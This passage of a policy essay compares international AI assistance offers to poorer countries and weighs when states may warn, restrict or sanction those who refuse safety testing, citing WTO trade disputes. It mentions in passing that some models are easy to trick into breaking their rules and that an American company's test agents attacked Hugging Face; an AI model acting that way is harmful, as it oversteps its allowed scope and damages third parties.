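
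Xi presented WAICO as an answer to "the call of the Global South", in the words of KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres, who attended the signing, called it a "natural development" of an initiative China launched in 2023. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes a more strategic motive. In its account, China wants to help write the world's rules for AI, and its cheap models, which anyone can download and modify, give other governments a reason to listen to it.

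Critics of WAICO disagree about the danger it poses. In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 warns that WAICO could make state control of information look like normal international practice, partly through the officials it trains. CEIAS researcher Veronika Blablová thinks WAICO mostly brings together activities that China already runs with individual countries. She expects Chinese norms to spread through Chinese models and infrastructure rather than through documents. The economist Alicia García Herrero sees a commercial plan to make open models the global default and take customers from American companies.

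Blablová's explanation fits the agreement best, since WAICO has almost no power to make a member adopt a rule. A ministry that builds its helpline on a Chinese model, stores the records with a Chinese cloud company and sends its staff to Chinese courses will still find it expensive to switch. Switching could also take longer than the year needed to leave WAICO.

Once the ministry has downloaded an open model's weights, the supplier cannot take them back, which is a protection no treaty clause could give. According to Chatham House, Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download the companies' models. If China stopped the downloads, the ministry could keep using its copy but would get no newer versions.

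Safety is the weaker part of this offer. Blablová notes that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into breaking their rules than comparable Western ones, and suggests that WAICO could help by encouraging stricter tests. WAICO would then have to publish faults in its host country's most successful exports, so a ministry should also want tests from another source.

### American exports

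The United States offers AI mainly as a product. In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting complete packages of American AI. A group of companies can propose a package of chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications for a particular country, and the government can support the sale with loans and guarantees. The order's stated aims are for other countries to adopt American technology, standards and ways of governing AI, and to depend less on technology from America's adversaries.

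Such a package could be the ministry's quickest way to get a working chatbot, and its security measures might be better than any the ministry could arrange itself. But American companies put the package together and American officials choose which ones to support, so the ministry can bargain over the price more easily than over the design. The ministry would also have to repay a government loan even if the chatbot worked poorly in the ministry's four languages.

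Governments can also change the terms after a sale. The US government promotes American exports, but its June order took two Anthropic models away from foreign users. Blablová calls American policy confusing and fast-changing, citing short export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models, and thinks China may look like a more predictable partner. That difference may not last, given the reported Chinese discussions about downloads.

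Some conditions, such as requiring buyers of advanced chips to prevent their resale, protect against a risk that comes with the technology. Other terms may be a reward for political help. A headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the United States relaxed its chip controls for the United Arab Emirates after the country's support in the Iran conflict. The headline is weak evidence of a bargain, but if there was one, it was unrelated to how well the Emirates would safeguard the chips.

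American officials say that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, and they took the same position in Geneva, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* reports that a Chinese research institute describes the American approach as one of export controls, exclusive small groups and technology blocs. The institute is not neutral, but a ministry in a country outside those groups might describe the approach similarly.

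### Europe and the Paris Call

The EU's largest influence on poorer countries comes from its AI Act, which is a condition of selling in Europe, not a form of aid. A vendor that meets the Act's requirements for European customers will have test records that a ministry in one of these countries can ask to see. Asking costs the ministry nothing and doesn't oblige it to follow the Act, though a vendor that depends on European sales must comply.

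In June 2025 the European Commission proposed a "tech business offer", which would combine public and private European investment in partner countries' digital systems. It would help European companies find customers, as the American packages do for American companies, but the EU puts more emphasis on human rights when explaining its motives. Caster treats Europe and China as direct competitors for influence over AI rules. Recipients mainly complain about the Brussels Effect that Okolo and Raji describe.

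Neither the Paris Call nor a separate call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models gives the ministry a tester or money. According to Global Issues, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the Norwegian and Finnish call by 20 November. The Paris Call could help the ministry indirectly if the common framework for evaluating models produced results that anyone could read. A state can refuse to sign the Paris Call without penalty, unless other governments follow President Macron's suggestion and make the principles a condition of access to their markets.

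### The network of safety institutes

The network of national AI safety institutes is closest to what the ministry needs, because its members test models. According to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), the United States promoted the network's creation and worked with other countries on joint tests of advanced models. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were eight rich countries, the EU and Kenya.

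Joint testing lets poorer members do part of the work themselves. When the network tested models in ten languages, one was Kiswahili, which only Kenya could assess. A Kenyan tester who grades answers with colleagues from London and Singapore learns how they judge doubtful cases, and can show them problems they would have missed. Participation is voluntary, and a member that left could still use open tools such as Inspect.

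The founders said they wanted a common scientific understanding of AI risks and tests comparable across borders. Critics could object that a group of ten can write methods that everyone else then has to use. The group also has no budget of its own for poorer countries. At the launch, the American government earmarked $3.8 million through its aid agency, USAID, for safe and responsible AI in partner countries. It closed USAID the following year, so the money is best counted as pledged rather than paid.

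### Regional hosts

In his September speech, Rwanda's prime minister said the country's National AI Agency was ready to host shared testing for the region and to help other African countries learn to evaluate advanced systems themselves, KT Press reported. The ministry would get testers in a nearer time zone who may already speak one of its languages. Rwanda would gain influence and perhaps some of the donors' money. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, gave a motive many African governments share, which is to have enough skill to make their own choices about AI without each building a frontier model.

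It is still only an offer, and nobody has announced who would pay, how other governments would share control, or what would happen to the data they sent.

ASEAN's leaders endorsed an AI Safety Network in October 2025, when Malaysia held the chair. ASEAN works by consensus, so no member can force a test or a standard on another, but one reluctant government can also hold up the rest. Seven of ASEAN's 11 members have joined WAICO, while Singapore belongs to the network of safety institutes. Southeast Asia can therefore draw on both and compare their advice.

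The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a bloc that includes China, Russia and India, has promised members support for AI investment "on a voluntary basis" and with respect for their sovereignty, according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. That wording protects recipients from pressure to accept support, but it leaves donors equally free to stop providing it.

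### The terms side by side

| Offer | What it gives | Who decides | What it asks in return | Cost of leaving | Money so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN | A forum, 27 centres, a proposed fund and risk framework | All member states on the forum; not settled for the fund | Very little | Almost none | About $3 billion sought; no donors named |
| WAICO | Courses, cooperation centres, help finding suppliers | Members by consensus or two-thirds; China on its own gifts | Dues | A year's notice, plus any Chinese systems to replace | 5,000 training places promised |
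| American exports | Chips, cloud services, models and security as a package | American companies and officials | Payment, and security or perhaps political conditions | High once services depend on the package | Loans and guarantees for approved sales |
| EU and Paris Call | Published rules and records; investment linked to European firms | The EU; the call's signatories | Compliance from firms that sell in Europe | None for the ministry; the European market for a vendor | None for testing under the call |
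| Safety institutes | Joint tests and shared methods | The members | Staff time | Loss of new shared work; open tools remain | $3.8 million earmarked at the launch |
| Rwanda's offer | Shared testing and training | Not settled | Not settled | Low if members keep their own copies | None announced |

The offers that provide the most are the hardest to leave. This is partly unavoidable, since a ministry will miss a working national system more than an invitation to a meeting. But donors can also change how hard it is to leave, for example through who holds the data and whether the tests run on any developer's model.

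### Designs that protect the freedom to refuse

A single donor can adopt some protections right away by writing them into a contract, while others require agreement among many governments. A ministry whose chatbot is already taking calls should probably ask for the contractual protections first.

The donor and the ministry agree at the start on a date when the ministry will take over the testing. Suppose the vendor updates the chatbot four times a year and an institute needs 20 staff days to test each update alone. Over three years the institute would spend 240 days, and the ministry would still depend on it. If the institute taught the ministry's staff as it tested, it might spend 30 days on each update in the first year, 10 in the second and five in the third, for a total of 180.

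The saving depends on the ministry's testers staying. If they all left after the first year and the institute had to train replacements, the total would be 280 days. The testing would probably also be less rigorous for a while, since beginners miss things. The institute could repeat a sample of the ministry's tests until the two sets of results agreed.

Donors often require recipients to spend aid on goods from companies in the donor's country. The OECD has estimated that this raises costs by 15 to 30 percent. For a ministry buying a chatbot, the larger danger is that the company selling it would also supply the tests.

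A donor government may give less if it drops the requirement, because it no longer expects sales in return. If it offered $500,000 without conditions instead of the $1 million, the ministry would be free to choose a product but would get less help. A reasonable compromise is to let the donor sell the chatbot but have someone else test it, and to pay for the testing with money that the ministry keeps whichever product it buys.

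Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the network of safety institutes. If one group attached a condition to its help that Kenya disliked, Kenya could refuse and still seek help from the other.

Dealing with several donors takes work. A ministry with two testers may spend much of their time on two sets of forms, and two test methods can give scores that nobody knows how to compare. Donors that compete for influence may also drop the conditions that protect callers. If one asks for monthly incident reports and the other asks for nothing, a busy minister may choose the second. Competing donors can also demand that a state pick a side, as Blablová's warning of a geopolitical divide in AI suggests.

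When many governments pay into one fund, the ministry receiving the money cannot tell whose it is, and no single donor can easily use it to ask for a favour. It also matters who votes on the fund's decisions. The UN's proposed fund could give recipients as many votes as donors, as the ozone treaty's fund does, but nothing guarantees it will.

Donors keep some influence even when their money is pooled. More than 75 percent of the World Health Organization's budget consists of voluntary contributions that donors can withdraw at any time, and Lawfare reports that critics accuse it of caring more about pleasing donors than about health. If one government supplied half of the $3 billion, everyone on the fund's board would know that its departure would halve the fund. Fixed dues or pledges for several years would help, but some governments would then pledge less. The greatest drawback is delay.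 Guterres announced consultations on the fund in September 2025, and more than a year later it had no named donors.

**Regional hosts.** A host in the region costs less to reach and can serve several countries that share a language. Moving the testing out of the United States or China can also keep it going through a dispute with either government. But a ministry may trust a neighbour less than a distant power. Congo's government, for example, accuses Rwanda of backing rebels in Congo, so it would be very unlikely to send records of its citizens' medical calls to Kigali.

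Hosts could reduce this problem by sending testers and software to the ministry instead of collecting its data. Two smaller centres would also be safer than one, but would spread scarce experts more thinly. The UN's 27 centres could be a starting point, if enough of them learn to test AI for safety as well as teach people to use it.

Recipients are freer to refuse a standard when they helped write it, because they can object before everyone else depends on it. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay want a UN trust fund to pay for poorer countries' participation, like the one that supports the UN's climate panel. They also want a small group of countries to run joint regulatory sandboxes on equal terms.

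A standard that 170 countries write will take longer than one from three companies, and it may be vaguer, since the easiest way to settle a dispute over a number is to leave it out. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay propose saving time by building a common baseline from existing texts, including those of the OECD and the G7. That is sensible for matters such as publishing safety procedures. But most developing countries had no part in writing the OECD and G7 texts, so they would need the right to reopen the choices that matter to them, such as which languages a test must cover.

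Normally only the donor reviews the recipient, but the ministry could also review the institute. Each year it could report on whether the institute's questions made sense to local clinicians, whether its staff arrived when promised and which conditions got in the way. *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) proposes something similar on a larger scale, a review led by developing countries of the harms and benefits they have experienced from AI after deployment.

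Such reviews take perhaps two weeks a year of one tester's time, which the ministry can hardly spare. The ministry may also be too polite in them, since few officials will criticise the people who pay for their testing. It would be franker if it sent its report to the UN network or a regional host, which could combine it with other reports before the institute saw it.

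## What may be done when help is refused

Suppose an institute offers to test an AI system free of charge, in the right languages, and to let the recipient keep the test questions. The only condition is that the recipient fixes any dangerous faults. The recipient declines and keeps running the system. What others may then do depends mainly on who could get hurt.

### Who bears the risk

A cooperative of 300 farmers uses an AI model to decide when to plant. It turns down the institute's help because its members do not want outsiders reading their accounts. The members are risking their own crops, and they consent to the risk. They know that nobody has tested the model and that a bad recommendation could ruin a harvest, and any of them may ignore its advice.

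The health ministry turns the institute down too, because a bad result would embarrass the minister before an election. People who call the ministry assume that someone has checked the chatbot's advice, so the ministry is putting its own people at risk without their consent.

The government with the AI payment agent also declines safeguards, although a failure would spread to banks abroad. It is endangering people in other countries, who cannot vote in its elections.

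In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against someone only to prevent harm to others, not merely for the person's own good. He also held that a risk people accept freely and without being deceived is their own affair. The institute may therefore argue with the farmers as long as they will listen, but nobody may force a test on them. Even this case is not entirely clear, because a lost harvest could leave children hungry who never agreed to the risk.

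The ministry's callers are "others" in Mill's sense, so his principle allows someone to stop the ministry. Sovereignty, a state's right to govern its own territory without outside interference, gives the country's own courts, parliament and voters the first claim to do so. They know what other medical advice is available, and they have to live with the decision. This argument is weaker where callers can neither vote nor sue. But a foreign government that punished the ministry by cutting off vaccine money would hurt the people it wanted to protect.

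Mill himself made an ugly exception for peoples he called barbarians, whom he thought it legitimate to rule by despotism, provided it improved them. He worked for the East India Company for 35 years. A leading state that overruled a poorer country because its officials supposedly could not judge AI would be reasoning similarly. If a country lacks testers, other states have a reason to offer help, but not to take over its decision.

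Sovereignty protects the payment agent's government much less, because it does not include a right to endanger other countries. States already have some duty to prevent serious harm across borders, though it is unclear how far this duty extends to AI. The ethics of self-defence also applies. A defender must have good evidence of a threat, choose the mildest response that works, and do no more harm than the threat justifies. The burden should fall on those responsible for the danger.

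The agent exposes the leading state to an expected loss of $40 million a year (4 percent of $1 billion). Suppose the leading state's banks could reduce that to $10 million by capping the payments they accept from the agent, which would cost the poorer country $5 million a year in lost business. The cap is a reasonable defence and hardly coercive, since the banks are only limiting their own exposure. A trade embargo that cost the country $300 million would be unnecessary, and most of the exporters it ruined would have had nothing to do with the agent.

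Banks and borders could not offer similar protection against a laboratory that planned to publish the weights of a model able to help someone make a pathogen. Nobody could recall the weights once they were public. The case for leaving a laboratory alone after it refuses help is weakest here, because everyone else would bear the risk and could do little to avoid it.

### From a question to a sanction

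| Response | Evidence needed | Who may do it | How to keep it proportionate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask why, and improve the offer | Only the refusal | Anyone | Stop when the recipient has clearly had enough |
| Publish findings | Tests that others can repeat | Anyone who obtained the results lawfully | Give the operator time to fix faults, and leave out details that help attackers |
| Warn users | A fault likely to hurt them | Local bodies first; outsiders if those do nothing | Name the fault and a safer alternative |
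| Refuse to buy | Reasonable doubt about the product | Any buyer | Refuse only that product |
| Restrict supply | Strong evidence that the supplied item adds to the danger | The supplier, or its government under a law that allows appeals | Withhold only that item, with notice where there is time |
| Sanction | Serious danger to outsiders that independent experts confirm, after milder steps have failed or clearly would fail | An international body or, if none can act, the threatened states together | Aim at those responsible, and stop when the danger ends |

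Those who refuse help often have good reasons. Pakistan's officials feared a back door in American weapon locks, and the ministry may fear that recordings of its callers will end up abroad. If so, the institute could run its tests on the ministry's own computers.

If the ministry still refused, the institute might be able to test the chatbot by calling it, where local law allowed. Suppose 12 of 500 answers about fever were dangerous. The institute could send the ministry the results and publish them after 90 days, as computer security researchers often do, or sooner if callers were in immediate danger.

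Warnings can also do harm. If 2 percent of the chatbot's 10,000 daily answers are dangerous, a general warning that drove away half the callers would prevent 100 dangerous answers a day and 4,900 acceptable ones. Some of those callers could see a nurse, but others would have no advice at all. A warning not to trust the chatbot on children's doses would cause fewer callers to miss acceptable answers.

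Restricting supply counts as defence only if the supplied item contributes to the danger. A cloud company may stop running an unsafe payment agent on its servers, and a chip maker may stop selling to a laboratory with a dangerous pathogen model. Withholding vaccines to make the agent's developer or the laboratory comply would use an unrelated need as leverage. Penalties can also spread further than intended, as when banks avoid whole countries because they are on money-laundering lists.

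For the farmers, outsiders should only ask and offer information. For the chatbot, they should normally stop at warning callers and refusing to buy the product themselves. Supply restrictions could be justified against the payment agent if capping its payments was not enough. Sanctions should be reserved for dangers like the pathogen model, and even then the laboratory's own government should have the first chance to act.

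### Safety rules in trade law

A leading state might also require every imported product that contains AI to pass a safety test. For example, if a company in the ministry's country exports blood pressure monitors with a built-in AI model, the monitors would have to pass. The main rules on such a requirement would come from the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, which binds the organization's members.

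Under this agreement, the importing state may protect health, safety and national security. It must not treat foreign monitors worse than similar domestic ones, or restrict trade more than its aim requires. It should generally build on suitable international standards where they exist, and it must consider accepting another country's rules as equivalent if they achieve the same aim. If a draft departs from international standards and could significantly affect trade, the state must let other governments comment on it. It must also give exporters time to adapt. In an emergency it can skip the advance notice.

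The agreement also contains a duty to help. If a poorer member asks, other members must give it advice and technical assistance, including help meeting their rules, on "mutually agreed terms and conditions". The least developed countries have priority. The poorer member decides whether to ask and can reject the terms, so this comes close to help that leaves a recipient free. But the agreement sets no minimum amount, so a donor could count a two-day course as assistance.

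It is less clear how far these rules cover AI. The agreement covers goods but not services, so it would apply to the monitor but probably not to a chatbot that people reach by phone. Governments already notify the WTO committee on technical barriers of their AI rules, but *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) lists whether AI fits the agreement as an unresolved challenge. *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* (Benifei, 2026) points out that AI affects goods, services and data flows, which come under different trade rules. The agreement also excludes the specifications governments write for their own purchases, which a separate procurement agreement covers for the countries that have joined it. A government that refuses to buy an untested chatbot therefore has more freedom than one that bans it from the market.

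A dispute over cigarettes shows how little a poorer exporter can demand. In 2009 the United States banned flavoured cigarettes, including clove cigarettes, most of which came from Indonesia, but exempted menthol cigarettes, nearly all of which were American. Indonesia's clove cigarette exports to the United States fell from about $15 million in 2008 to zero in 2010. In the WTO's *United States – Measures Affecting the Production and Sale of Clove Cigarettes* (2011), a panel found that the ban helped reduce youth smoking but discriminated against the Indonesian product. It also found that the United States had failed to notify other members of the draft in time and had given exporters too little time to adapt. Third World Network reported that the Appellate Body upheld the findings that the ban was discriminatory and that three months was too little time to adapt.

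Indonesia lost its claim that the United States had failed to "take account of" its special needs as a developing country. The panel held that this duty meant considering those needs, not satisfying them, and letters showed that American officials had discussed Indonesia's objections. Warikandwa and Osode (2014), in *Managing the Trade-Public Health Linkage in Defence of Trade Liberalisation*, question how such letters could be enough when the ban still went ahead. The panel was right that a country need not exempt a harmful product just because a poor country makes it, since a faulty monitor is equally dangerous wherever it comes from. But the critics also have a point, because a duty that a few letters can fulfil gives an exporter very little, and help in passing the test would be more useful.

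An older case of pressure on governments is the United States' ban on shrimp from countries that did not require fishing boats to use devices that let sea turtles escape from the nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO. In 1998 its Appellate Body accepted the aim of protecting turtles but ruled against how the United States had pursued it. The body said that perhaps the most conspicuous flaw was the ban's "intended and actual coercive effect" on the policies of foreign governments.

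The Appellate Body also found that the United States:

- required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, whatever their conditions;
- excluded shrimp caught with the right devices if they came from the waters of a country it had not certified;
- had not seriously tried to negotiate with the complainants before imposing the ban, though it negotiated a treaty with countries in the Americas;
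- gave 14 countries in and around the Caribbean three years to adapt and far more help with the technology, while others had four months;
- gave applicants no formal hearing, no written reasons and no appeal.

According to WTO minutes, Thailand told other members it had brought the case more for the principle than for the money. However, the judges did not forbid trade measures to protect turtles. When Malaysia challenged the revised American rule, a second WTO panel examined the negotiations, the exporters' circumstances and the technical assistance. It upheld the rule on condition that the United States kept trying in good faith to reach an agreement.

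A ban on all AI products from countries that had not signed the Paris Call would repeat several of these faults, because it would exclude safe monitors as well as dangerous ones. Testing the monitor itself would be much easier to defend, especially if the importing state first offered every exporter the same help and enough time.

These protections are weaker than they look. The WTO's Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments, so a government that loses a case can stall the ruling by appealing. States may also invoke the standard security exception in trade agreements. Bot Populi's *What does trade have to do with AI regulation* criticises this exception as too narrow for governments that want to regulate AI, but a poorer exporter might worry more that a leading state would interpret it too broadly.

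### The argument over binding the unwilling

Those who want binding limits start from the fact that one careless developer could cause a catastrophe. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) quotes Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who wrote in 2023 that AI governance "must be watertight everywhere". Nobody can compensate the dead, so limits have to come before the harm. People whom a foreign laboratory endangers never agreed to the risk. If freedom means not being at another's mercy, as Pettit argues, they have as strong a claim to it as the laboratory does.

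Suppose publishing a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an epidemic that killed 10 million people, which is 10,000 expected deaths. If stopping publication cost the developer $50 million, that would be $5,000 per life saved, which is very cheap. But if the chance were 1 in a million, it would be $5 million per life. Nobody can measure such a probability well, so whoever supplies the estimate largely decides the result. With large enough stakes, someone could use a guess to justify almost any sanction, even a war.

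Opponents of binding limits therefore ask who would supply the estimate. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that AI models may be developed in only a couple of places but that the risk can travel anywhere, Global Issues reported. The leaders in AI create most of the danger, and an American company's test agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The leaders would also be judging a matter in which they have a stake, as American officials did when they alone decided which countries could sell shrimp. They could also use safety as an excuse to hold rivals back. The ban on clove cigarettes had a genuine health purpose, but it spared the competing American product.

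This objection is powerful against limits that leaders write for others, but much weaker against limits that bind the leaders first. Suppose the leaders' systems account for 95 of every 100 units of danger. Halving the leaders' share would remove 47.5 units, while eliminating everyone else's would remove only five, so starting with the leaders is more effective as well as fairer. But if strict limits eventually brought the leaders down to five units, the others would account for half of the remaining danger. A laboratory that planned to publish the pathogen model could not justify doing so on the grounds that a larger laboratory had once been more dangerous.

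The leaders might reply that accepting limits first would let an unwilling rival overtake them. They could partly address this by accepting limits for a fixed period and renewing them only if others joined. It would be simpler to base the rule on what a system can do instead of where its developer is. Any model that gave substantial help with a pathogen would need an outside test before release. The leaders would be the first to reach that threshold, while the crop disease app in São Paulo would never reach it. The rule would also have to cover the leaders' existing models, or it would mainly burden newcomers.

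Less-resourced countries could not be left out. Abungu and colleagues argue that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could host data centres that train dangerous models, or their developers could make an open model more dangerous by training it further. Countries in the global South have also shaped international rules on climate change and medicine patents, so a limit written without them would probably meet organised resistance. At the UN General Assembly in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, though raising concerns falls far short of agreeing to enforcement.

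Binding limits on developers and states that refuse help are therefore defensible for a small class of dangers, if the leading developers and states already obey the same limits and an independent body judges the evidence. The accused should get a hearing, written reasons and an appeal, none of which the shrimp exporters got.

The party that refuses could also be a leader in AI. If a leading company refused an outside test of its strongest model, a small state such as Barbados could publish what it knew, warn its citizens and refuse to buy. But it has no chips to withhold, and its sanctions would hardly be noticed. Smaller states would have to act together to use these stronger measures effectively, which is another reason to want common rules.

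### Offers with a penalty behind them

If a state tells the ministry to accept its testers or lose export markets, it is making a threat rather than an offer the ministry can freely refuse, however good the testers are.

Penalising a state or developer for running a dangerous system is different from penalising it for refusing help. Most countries punish people who drive without a licence, but a learner can still turn down a particular driving school. Similarly, the government with the payment agent could reject a leader's safeguards and hire its own engineers, go to another donor or switch the agent off. It can refuse the help without penalty, but it must still meet the safety requirement, which needs its own justification.

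Developers can't freely refuse help with safety testing if they have no other way to meet the regulator's requirement. If the regulator accepted results only from a single institute in London, refusing that institute's help would mean failing the requirement, and the institute could ask for almost anything in return. To keep refusal possible, the regulator should accept equivalent tests from any competent body. The donor should also have no say in the penalty for failing the requirement and should attach no conditions beyond those the work requires.

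Sometimes a recipient expects a penalty for refusing help, even though nobody has mentioned one. A donor that does not intend to punish refusal should say so in writing, and could make this credible by continuing its other aid to countries that have refused. If a donor intends to enforce a safety requirement, it should publish the rule, the evidence and the penalty before it offers help. The recipient can then judge the requirement and the help separately, and challenge the requirement without giving up the help.
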